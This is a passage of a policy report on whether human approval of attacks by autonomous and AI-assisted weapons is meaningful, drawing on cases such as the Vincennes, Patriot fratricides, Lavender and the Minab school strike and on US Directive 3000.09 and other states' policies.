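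This definition is more useful for checking approvals than the two older phrases because each part can fail separately and an investigator can look for the failure. But it sets no threshold for how much foresight or how many seconds are enough. It also describes only a capacity, so an officer who has the information, the time and the power but doesn't bother to use them still meets it. And because the project applies it to everyone from the engineer to the operator, an army could point to an engineer who understood the system even if the person approving attacks did not. For authorization, the person who approves the attack must have all three capacities.

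### Understanding: the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its Aegis combat system tracked the aircraft, but the captain, Will Rogers, made the decision to fire. He believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was about to attack.

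Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official investigation, compared the crew's memories with the data Aegis had recorded. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing through about 12,000 feet inside a commercial air corridor and transmitting a civilian code. Crew members had reported it descending and speeding up toward the ship. They had also linked it to a military code. An operator had probably picked up that code from another plane by leaving the identification equipment trained on the airfield at Bandar Abbas, where both airliners and fighters were based. No equipment setting explained the descent they reported, and Fogarty concluded that "stress, task fixation, and unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role.

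Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first regarding the aircraft as a possible threat and deciding to fire, and he could have refused. His approval was therefore more than a formality, but it rested on reports that contradicted the ship's own data. The captain of USS Sides, a frigate nearby, judged the same aircraft to be no threat, so a better understanding was possible. The displays on the Vincennes were unhelpful because someone had to compare successive altitude readings during a gunfight to tell whether a plane was climbing.

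The machine's altitude reading was correct and the humans got it wrong, which is a fair point for people who favor more autonomy. But a correct altitude doesn't identify an airliner, so a person or other software still has to interpret it.

On 23 March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery near the Iraqi border shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. A British board of inquiry found that the system had misclassified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, because of how the plane was flying. The criteria for that classification were very broad, and nobody had adapted them to the missiles Iraq was likely to have. The plane's friend-or-foe transponder had probably failed too.

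The Patriot crew had about a minute. They had trained to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it. The crew understood the label on the screen but didn't know how easily the system could misapply it to a friendly plane. A person who authorizes force has to understand how the system can go wrong.

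Ten days later another Patriot unit destroyed an American Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, after the system mistook the plane for a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and reported in 2005 that the system worked largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. Such automation might suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq nearly everything in the sky was friendly. The batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, so even a small rate of false alarms endangered far more friends than enemies. The board recommended more operator involvement and control.

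Bode finds the same difficulties in air-defence systems generally. Crews have little to do for long periods and then must act within seconds, and the systems are too complex for them to follow. Under these conditions, even a conscientious operator may not understand what the system is doing.

### Time: the reports about Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call published interviews by Yuval Abraham with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Early in the war, they said, officers checked a sample of several hundred names, found the program about 90 percent accurate, and received permission to use its lists widely. Lavender is a decision-support system, so a human still formally approved the target of every strike.

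The officers said a reviewer often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorizing a bombing, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, because the militant groups had no women in their armed wings. One officer said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

The Israeli army denied this, saying that it uses no artificial intelligence system to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack, and said analysts must examine each target independently. The army therefore acknowledges that the database exists but disputes how people used it. Its statement partly describes what the rules required, while the officers described what happened under pressure, so both accounts could be partly true. No public record of the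 reviews exists that would settle the question. The agreement among six insiders is substantial evidence, but they were anonymous, so readers cannot check what each of them was in a position to see.

Outsiders had a similar problem with the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used it to attack without human supervision. The manufacturer replied that an operator performs every mission. But Bode notes that the company had earlier advertised the drone as having both autonomous and manual modes.

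If the officers' account of the 20 seconds is right, the shortage of time was only part of the problem. Checking that a target is male can reveal that a woman was listed by mistake, but not that a man was listed because he shares a militant's name or has inherited his phone. Even with ten minutes, a reviewer who could see only the program's own output would have done little better.

### What a thousand reviews would take

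Suppose that software proposes 1,000 targets and 10 percent of them are wrong. If reviewers catch a fifth of the 100 errors and never reject a correct target, they approve 980 targets, 80 of them wrong. The error rate is then 8.2 percent, compared with 10 percent without review.

| Share of errors caught | Wrong targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One in five | 80 | 8.2% |
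| Half | 50 | 5.3% |
| Nine in ten | 10 | 1.1% |

These numbers are illustrative, but the number of rejections is a poor measure of the quality of a review. A reviewer who rejected a fifth of the targets at random would also stop 20 of the errors, along with 180 correct targets, and 10 percent of the remaining targets would still be wrong. To learn how many errors its reviewers catch, an army would have to test them on cases where it already knows the answer.

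The 1,000 reviews take 5.6 hours at 20 seconds each and 167 hours at ten minutes each. Twenty-one people could complete the ten-minute reviews in one eight-hour shift. The US struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of this year's war, and a military able to do that could surely find 21 reviewers, or several times as many if each target needed an hour. For fixed targets, then, a lack of time for review is often the result of decisions about staffing and how soon the attack must begin. Adding reviewers does not allow more time to assess a missile launcher that will drive off in three minutes.

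The calculation holds whether or not a ten-minute review would catch more errors than a 20-second one. That depends on what the reviewer can consult and whether they are willing to disagree with the software.

### Power: whether people overrule the machine

Psychologists have studied people's willingness to defer to automation for decades. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had 80 students monitor gauges in a simulated flight. Half had an automated aid that was usually right, and they knew that the gauges were always right. Students with the aid noticed 59 percent of the events it failed to report, while students without it noticed 97 percent of the same events. Most students with the aid also followed it when it told them to do something that the gauges contradicted.

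Horowitz and Kahn (2024) studied automation bias in a military setting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They recruited representative samples totalling 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom, and asked them to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After giving a first answer, participants could receive a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI system and change their answer. The researchers also varied how competent they made the adviser sound.

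In one study, people who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to over-rely on it, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Harder tasks and a more impressive description of the adviser also changed how people responded. A short introductory course might therefore make sceptical reviewers overconfident, but the study did not test this, since it compared different people and did not train anyone. Its participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake.

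In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook and colleagues (2024) showed participants images of civilian victims of drone strikes to make the stakes feel real, then asked them to decide, in a simulation, whether to fire at targets they had only glimpsed. A robot agreed or disagreed with each choice at random. Across two experiments with 558 people, participants reversed their decision in roughly six or seven of every ten cases where the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent. Nobody had told them that the robot was reliable, although it can be reasonable to defer to an adviser after only glimpsing a target.

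Two experiments from 2025 tested medical professionals. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The experts abandoned a correct first estimate after wrong advice in about 7 percent of cases, far less often than Holbrook's volunteers did. Time pressure did not increase how often this happened, though it seemed to make the errors larger.

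In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, into two groups. One group received correct suggestions from a language model, and the other received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of six cases. The first group averaged about 85 percent on diagnosis and the second about 73 percent. Some of that difference may reflect the loss of good advice, because no group worked without AI. The result still suggests that 20 hours of training falls well short of fully protecting doctors from AI errors.

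The experiments show that people often fail to overrule a machine, that expertise helps, and that modest instruction may not. They don't measure how often this failure occurs in a targeting cell. They are also better evidence about whether people deliberate than about whether they have the power to refuse, since many participants didn't disagree even though all were free to.

An approver can also lack the power to decide in a more literal sense. In the F/A-18 case, according to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the Patriot battery was in automatic mode with its launchers on standby when a missile track appeared. An order came to bring the launchers to ready. The people involved meant to prepare to fire, but once the launchers were ready the automatic system fired immediately, leaving nobody a further chance to decide.

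Superiors can also take away a reviewer's power to reject targets. One of the officers who described Lavender recalled superiors constantly pressing for more targets, and shouting. A reviewer in that position can technically reject a name, but will have to explain why they approved so few to someone who wants more strikes. A reject button is weak evidence of power if reviewers face consequences for rejecting targets but not for approving them.

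### What investigators have found about the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, at least one US missile hit a primary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab, according to a reconstruction by the Associated Press (2026). Iranian officials said more than 150 people were killed, including around 120 schoolchildren, while The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put the total at 175 or more.

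The fullest published findings come from a fact-finding mission of independent experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council. In September, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces had carried out the strike, and no evidence of any military use of the school (Reuters, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*). The experts said the US had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there and had not adequately verified it. They concluded that US forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. They also rejected the explanation that the missile had gone astray, because they believed the school building was the intended point of impact (Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*).

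"Reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the findings are not binding. The US State Department said it gives them no credibility. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treated the reported use of outdated data as a failure to take all feasible precautions. The US government has not formally accepted blame, although an internal military inquiry reportedly made a preliminary finding in March that the US was responsible. In October, Pentagon officials were planning to withhold the full report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

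Almost all the information about AI's role therefore comes from people who described an unpublished inquiry to journalists. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, Bloomberg's sources said that some staff at US Central Command relied too heavily on Palantir's Maven Smart System and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. They also blamed cuts to civilian-protection staff and an order for an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to finalize targets. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

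The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* reports that an analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, gives much the same account of the analyst's note.

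None of this shows that software chose the school. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Anthropic's language model Claude, which works alongside Maven, helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Even if that is right, it does not show that the school was one of them. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites former officials and people familiar with the campaign who thought the compound had probably been on a list that human analysts compiled over decades. According to them, comparing old and new satellite images, or even searching the internet, could have prevented the strike, and AI would have been good at both.

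These accounts differ on whether the approvers had a warning. Albergotti's sources said that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. But The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says three people told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored them for "expediency". If there were no alerts, the approvers lacked understanding and may not have known it. If there were, someone could have discovered the mistake but chose speed, which would fit the UN experts' finding of recklessness. The existence of alerts would also be hard to reconcile with the claim that staff were waiting for the software to warn them, unless the alerts belonged to a different system or had become so frequent that people stopped reading them. The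 Pentagon's report may show which account is correct.

The missiles were Tomahawks and the target was a building. By every account humans approved the attack, as Central Command's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, has insisted they always do. Nobody has reported that the approvers lacked the power to refuse, but they seem to have lacked current knowledge of the site, and possibly the time to get it. The case is evidence that target-by-target approval can fail badly even when the target is fixed and no autonomous weapon is involved.

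### Human error without the machine

Defenders of autonomous weapons can use these cases to argue that requiring human approval may add delay without adding much safety, because humans make such mistakes anyway. The Vincennes crew misread good data, and in the Minab case, analysts left a school on a target list.

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes a case that did not involve AI. In August 2009, Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers, twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorized them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

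Ramos understood his weapons, had some time to weigh the reports and had full power to say no, so his approval was real, even though it was wrong. An army can use the three-part test to check whether a person was in a position to decide, but passing the test does not make the decision correct. A wrong strike alone therefore never proves that the approval was a formality.

He thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome that day. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but he still wants a human to decide in close ground combat, where a crouching child could be playing, hiding or planting a bomb. His own mistake shows that a leader can use help, but it is weaker evidence for keeping the decision with a human, because we can infer little from it about whether a machine deciding alone would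 have done worse.

That comparison needs error rates for humans alone, machines alone and the two together, on the same targets. Two often-repeated figures put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at about 60 percent and human analysts' at 84 percent. UNDEF's *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán* attributes them to unnamed specialists and gives no date, so they may describe software that the Pentagon has since replaced. They would not explain Minab anyway, because the difficulty there was knowing what the building was now used for.

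A lower error rate can also come with more errors. If analysts prepare 50 targets a day and get 16 percent of them wrong, they make eight mistakes a day. Software that proposes 1,000 targets a day and gets 10 percent wrong makes 100. Whether that is worse depends on what the extra 950 attacks achieve, and on whether the slower army would have fought a longer war or just bombed less.

The other objection concerns artillery. Commanders lawfully fire shells at targets they cannot see, relying on a forward observer, a radar or a map, and nobody can call a shell back once it has been fired. Horowitz and Scharre rightly warned in 2015 against defining control so strictly that weapons in ordinary use would fail the definition. A rule that requires the authorizer to watch the target would forbid much of what armies have done for a century. The AutoPractices definition does not require this, since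 understanding can come through other people's reports.

The comparison with artillery fits some autonomous weapons well and others poorly. A gunner knows the coordinates and roughly how far the shells will scatter, so the remaining uncertainty is who is there. The shell also arrives within a minute or two. At the traffic rate assumed for the road, the chance that a new civilian vehicle appears is 0.8 percent within one minute, against 95 percent over the drone's six hours. The person who sent the drone also doesn't know where on the road it will strike. A loitering munition with a ten-minute limit over an empty training ground is fairly close to artillery. A person authorizing one that searches a valley all afternoon has to foresee much more than any gunner does.

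## What armed forces now require before an autonomous weapon may be used

Before the brigade commander can send a drone to search the road for six hours, officials must have approved that type of drone for service, and someone in the chain of command must approve this particular attack.

An autonomous weapon needs two approvals before it may be used in an attack. The first, approval to field the weapon, comes months or years before the battle. Engineers test the weapon, lawyers check whether troops could use it lawfully, and ministry officials decide whether the armed forces may have it and for what kinds of mission, but they don't authorize anyone to attack. They know how the weapon behaved in trials but nothing about the place where it will be used. The second, approval to use the weapon, covers one attack or a series of attacks. The rules of engagement determine who may give it, and that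 person knows something about the place but has to take most of the trial results on trust. Even a commander with authority to attack can't use a weapon that the ministry hasn't approved.

People easily confuse the two permissions because both involve "human judgment". A ministry may require designers to build weapons that let humans exercise judgment. A drone could meet that rule without requesting approval for any target, provided that the person launching it can decide where, when and against what it attacks.

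Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo in September to get counter-drone weapons to troops faster and reissued it in November, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). The memo changed the Pentagon's rules on fielding, but the Pentagon said it does not modify the rules on operational use. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should now finish reviewing such a weapon within ten days of receiving the necessary information, and that the services may not repeat a safety review unless a material change creates new risk. The memo also puts pressure on the people who approve requests, because anyone who rejects one must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force, while ExecutiveGov mentions no such duty for those who approve one.

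### Directive 3000.09, from 2012 to 2023

The Pentagon issued its directive on autonomy in weapons in November 2012, before the UN talks had begun. Paul Scharre recalls leading the working group that drafted it in his annotated edition of the current text (Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*). *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* calls it the first directive of its kind by any state. The 2012 version defined autonomous weapons and required anyone who wanted to develop one to pass a senior review or qualify for an exemption. It did not ban the weapons or require a "human in the loop", a phrase that did not appear in Pentagon policy, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* points out.

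The U.S. Department of Defense's January 2023 revision, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, kept that structure. It required weapons that use AI to be consistent with the department's ethical principles for AI, set out when a modified weapon needs a new review, and created a working group to advise the reviewers. The 2012 version had exempted supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases. The 2023 version also exempts those that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and networked defenses located away from the base they protect.

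The revised text also omits the 2012 requirement that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms be designed not to start choosing new targets when communications fail. The omission probably has little practical effect, because a weapon intended to choose new targets without a communications link counts as autonomous under both versions.

### Which weapons need the senior review

The default is that every autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three again before fielding. The directive exempts four groups:

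- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, and which have no autonomous mode;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed vehicles and ships, against sudden or massed attacks, if they fire only at materiel;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against materiel;
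- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force (jamming, for example) to materiel.

The Pentagon uses "materiel" to include aircraft and ships with people aboard. A Patriot battery defending a base would therefore probably qualify for the second exemption, even though Patriots shot down friendly planes in 2003. The exemption makes more sense for a ship's gun firing at missiles over open water.

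The directive does not apply to mines, unguided munitions, manually guided munitions, or cyber capabilities. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the 2023 revision, told reporters that other policies already govern cyber systems (DefenseScoop (2023)).

For the column on the road, the exemptions work out as follows.

| The commander's plan | Status under the directive | Senior review needed? |
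|---|---|---|
| An officer approves each tank, or marks one and lets the drone finish the attack | Semi-autonomous | No |
| An officer selects the column, and several munitions divide its tanks among themselves | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The drone selects vehicles and attacks unless a supervisor stops it | Autonomous, and not defensive | Yes |
| The drone attacks any tracked armoured vehicle on the road for six hours | Autonomous | Yes |
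| Engineers lay anti-vehicle mines | Outside the directive | No |

A drone that can switch between autonomous and semi-autonomous modes needs the review even if this commander would use only the semi-autonomous one.

The plan to attack the whole column is semi-autonomous because the directive treats "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as one specific target group. A general class of targets, or even a particular model of tank, doesn't count. Amoroso and Tamburrini drew a similar distinction between missiles fired at an identified line of tanks and a Brimstone missile searching a defined area. But the directive doesn't specify how recently the operator must have seen the group. An officer could select the column at noon and launch at five, by which time a bus might be driving between the tanks.

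Some homing munitions lock on to a target only after launch. The directive counts them as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the targets the operator selected. The same missile can therefore be semi-autonomous when a crew fires it at a ship alone at sea and autonomous when a crew fires it into a busy strait to find any warship.

### What the reviewers check

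The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff review the weapon before formal development. They verify that the design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment (a flexible standard with no fixed minimum). The weapon must also finish its attacks within a period and area consistent with the commander's intentions, and must stop or request new input if it can't. The reviewers also consider the risk to people and objects that are not targets, the precautions against failure and tampering, the test plans, and a preliminary legal review.

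Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research among the reviewers, who require results where they previously accepted plans. Tests must have assessed how well the weapon performs under realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and demonstrated that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Operators need an interface that is easy to understand, with clear steps for switching functions on and off, and adequate training in what the weapon can't do. Someone must be monitoring for changes in the environment, the data or the way troops use the weapon. Lawyers must have completed the full legal review.

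The list covers much of what went wrong with the Patriots in Iraq, from the crews' training to the classification criteria. But formal development begins fairly late in a large programme, after engineers have matured the technology, so by the first review a service may already have spent a lot of money and have a prototype it likes. The fielding review is harder to avoid, because "fielding" covers any release for operational use, including prototypes. A combat trial like Ukraine's ten-drone attack would probably count as fielding.

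The directive accepts some risk of mistakes. It defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission, and does not require the lowest possible risk, which could be achieved by never attacking. *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive* acknowledges that this can be read as weaker than IHL, which requires all feasible precautions, but argues that it is stricter than the 2012 text because accidents must now stay within an acceptable level. This argument is persuasive only if someone sets that level, and the directive doesn't give a number.

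The same article raises the concern that reviewers judge human control only "in the envisioned planning and employment processes", since troops may later use the weapon elsewhere. The directive partly addresses this by requiring a new review if the weapon's software, missions, surroundings, targets or likely countermeasures change so much that they fall outside the original approval. Combatant commanders, who run American operations in a region or field of activity, must also use each weapon in a manner consistent with its testing and approval. A commander who received a drone approved for hunting radars in a desert can't simply use it against trucks in a town. But the commander's own staff will usually decide whether a new use is substantially different from the approved one.

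The deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", which the directive does not define. The separate rules on testing, legal review and human judgment still apply, but three people outside the programme no longer check whether anyone followed them.

### What the directive leaves to commanders

Directive 3000.09 does not require a human to approve each target. A human may approve targets one by one, give approval before the final approach, supervise the weapon with the power to stop it, or approve attacks in advance within limits. The last two require a senior review unless an exemption applies. It is less clear whether the directive permits standing approval. It does not cover mines, and for other weapons it sets no maximum period of attack, requiring only that the period match the commander's intentions. A commander who intended a weapon to guard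 a pass for a year would not clearly violate the directive, although the reviewers might refuse to approve a weapon for that use.

People who authorize attacks with these weapons must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. The directive doesn't set their rank, what they must know about the road, or how old that knowledge may be. Rules of engagement, tactical manuals and orders cover those matters, and the US usually keeps the rules for a particular operation classified. The US therefore tells the public very little about who approves an attack, even though its public policy on approving autonomous weapons is one of the most detailed in the world.

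### Reviews that outsiders cannot see

It isn't publicly known how often the review has been used. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. The article suggested that either no proposed weapon had the combination of features that triggers a review or the Pentagon had granted waivers. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that an official told civil society groups in January 2023 that he could not comment on individual systems. Later that year, DefenseScoop (2023) found that officials seemed to follow an unwritten standard of not discussing which weapons have gone through the review or will.

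The 2019 answer is old, and it is better evidence that the exemptions were wide than that the review was weak. Weapons in service before 2012 were mostly defensive, and a developer who expects a hard review has a reason to keep a human selecting the targets. The directive may therefore have restrained designers even if it never stopped a weapon. Reviewers may also have approved several weapons since then. Congress should know more than the public, because it passed laws requiring the Pentagon to notify the defense committees of changes to the directive and to report periodically on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys.

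A report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, gives some idea of how the Pentagon checks AI projects before fielding them. The office surveyed ten officials, each from a different AI project, and some of the projects were weapons. Four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's own tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Most of the projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some were at an early stage. The division that helps teach staff about the tenets had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February. Directive 3000.09 requires monitoring for every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, but it is unclear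 from the survey whether any of the ten projects was an autonomous weapon.

### The new targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, without announcing it, a revised doctrine on joint targeting, the official procedure by which American forces decide what to attack. The document is unclassified but has not been released, and the newest public version dates from 2018. Bloomberg News reviewed the revised text, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report.

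A new chapter on the future describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a human initiating each action, and envisions a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require the armed forces to adopt completely autonomous systems. The doctrine warns against relying too much on AI output and holds commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks in their area. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't provide them.

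Human monitoring of an AI counts as supervision with power to stop only if the person monitoring can intervene in time, and Bloomberg's excerpts don't make clear whether they can. If that person can only watch, the attack rests on advance approval. The directive has allowed both regimes since 2012, with exemptions and reviews. The April text matters more as a sign of what planners now expect to become normal, since officers learn targeting from this doctrine.

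The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". This is hard to reconcile with a Phalanx gun in automatic mode, unless the Pentagon doesn't count the gun's software as AI. The statement also describes a practice that the directive does not require, so the Pentagon could abandon it without amending the directive.

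### The update ordered in June

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and ordered a review every year after that.

No updated directive could be found publicly as of early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or finished the text without releasing it. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, so some of the new rules may never be made public. The 2023 directive is the latest public version, but it may no longer be in force.

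The memorandum leaves unclear what an update would change. It attributes "undue bureaucracy" to earlier administrations and orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, which could mean a shorter review or wider exemptions. It also calls for AI that is reliable and controllable, and for rules that respect the chain of command. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". A system that a supervisor can stop would meet that definition, and so, arguably, would one whose software an engineer corrects after a bad strike. The memorandum doesn't mention human approval of targets.

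A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to ask what would offset the risks of a rapid update if it speeds up fielding, shortens testing or limits how far commanders and operators can exercise judgment (Gallego 2026). He also asked about friendly fire, the safety of civilians in countries that host American forces, and whether allies had received briefings on autonomous weapons. His office published the questions with a deadline of 26 June (Office of Senator Gallego 2026). The Patriot cases support the concern about friendly fire, which is a military one.

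### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September Hegseth announced a new command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots throughout the armed forces. It is to be led by a four-star officer and has a target date of 1 October 2027 (Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A memo of 30 November set earlier deadlines, including nominating a commander by 7 January (Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

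The command doesn't exist yet. According to the National Law Review, the president can create it under existing law, but the Senate must confirm its commander, and the special budget and buying powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that support in Congress is uncertain.

The new command's approved mission is to build and sustain uncrewed capabilities and integrate the forces with industry, which concerns fielding weapons far more than using them. The published plans give it no authority over individual attacks, but it could still affect them through training. At present the services and Special Operations Command must certify that operators know how to exercise appropriate judgment, and must submit weapons for senior review. If the new command took over those duties, an organization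 whose purpose is rapid adoption would also certify that troops are ready to use the weapons it promotes.

The Army is not waiting for the command; on 1 October its acting secretary ordered faster fielding of several systems, including "autonomous fires" and combat vehicles, by fiscal year 2028, the National Law Review reports. If these weapons are meant to select their own targets in an attack, each will need the two senior reviews or a waiver within about two years.

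### What other armed forces have published

No other military examined here has published anything as detailed as the American directive. Several have stated at the UN talks what kind of human role they support, but some of those statements are now old. Diplomatic papers are also weaker evidence than internal orders, because governments write them to influence a negotiation and officers don't have to obey them.

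**United Kingdom.** The Ministry of Defence's policy statement *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean real-time supervision or human-set limits on the weapon's operation, so the policy permits advance approval within limits. *Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive* lists Britain among the countries that called for meaningful human control in 2018, but the 2022 wording is about as flexible as the American policy's. The ministry's 2024 directive on dependable AI sets rules on who must take responsibility for an AI system's risks. The ministry has declined to adopt an official definition of autonomous weapons, which makes it harder to tell which weapons the 2022 policy covers. British lawyers review new weapons under Additional Protocol I, but the government does not publish the results.

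**China.** The Chinese army has published no rules on authorizing autonomous attacks. In a 2022 working paper for the GGE, China called autonomous weapons unacceptable if they are lethal, operate without any human intervention throughout the task, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any real weapon has all five features, so the unacceptable category is nearly empty. Under the paper's definition, acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, but humans must be able to suspend them at any time. This excludes even a drone that searches a valley without a radio link, because humans could not suspend it. Many weapons fit neither category, and the paper leaves their status open.

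Russia has told the UN Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) that each state should choose its own forms of human control, and that direct control is not the only option. Its papers mention limits on types of targets, duration and area, along with the ability to intervene and to deactivate the weapon. This position allows a human to approve the use of force in advance, within limits. If investigators are right that nobody could have recalled the drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia, Russian forces either do not require all of these controls together or do not apply them at all. The orders that would show which is the case are secret.

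**Israel.** Israel has told the GGE that human judgment will always be part of the process, but has not said that it must be exercised at the moment of attack. It has published no counterpart to the American directive. Its forces use Iron Dome under supervision, and Israeli industry makes the Harpy, which works under advance approval. The Israeli news site ynet reports that the army's target-generating software is officially described as decision support, but the detailed rules for human approval of its targets are not public.

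**Ukraine.** In June, Ukrainian officials described a prohibition on AI taking the final step against a human target. For attacks on people, this would rule out both advance approval and supervision with power to stop. It would allow more autonomy against fuel stores and equipment. No published order containing the prohibition can be found, so its exact scope is unknown, including whether a crewed tank counts as a human target. The ten-drone test near Bakhmut two years ago would have broken such a rule. Ukraine may have adopted the rule since then, or it may exempt tests.

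**NATO.** The alliance's 2021 AI strategy, revised in 2024, commits members to six principles, including lawfulness, clear human responsibility, and the ability to disengage a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles don't specify which of the five regimes members must use. Members own nearly all the weapons and decide what to field, while the North Atlantic Council approves the rules of engagement for a NATO operation. Two allies can therefore fly similar drones in the same operation under common rules of engagement, and one may still need an officer's approval for each target because its government requires it.

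All these policies permit target-by-target approval and approval before the final approach. As far as public evidence shows, they differ on the other three regimes.

| | Supervision with power to stop | Advance approval within limits | Standing approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes; senior review unless exempt | Yes; senior review unless exempt | No maximum period; directive excludes mines |
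| United Kingdom | Yes | Yes, if the limits give enough control | Not addressed |
| China | Yes | Apparently only if humans can suspend the attack | Hard to reconcile with its 2022 paper |
| Russia | Yes | Yes | Not addressed |
| Israel | Yes, in practice | Probably; no public rule | No public rule |
| Ukraine | Officials say not against people | Officials say not against people | No public rule |
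| NATO | Members decide | Members decide | Members decide |

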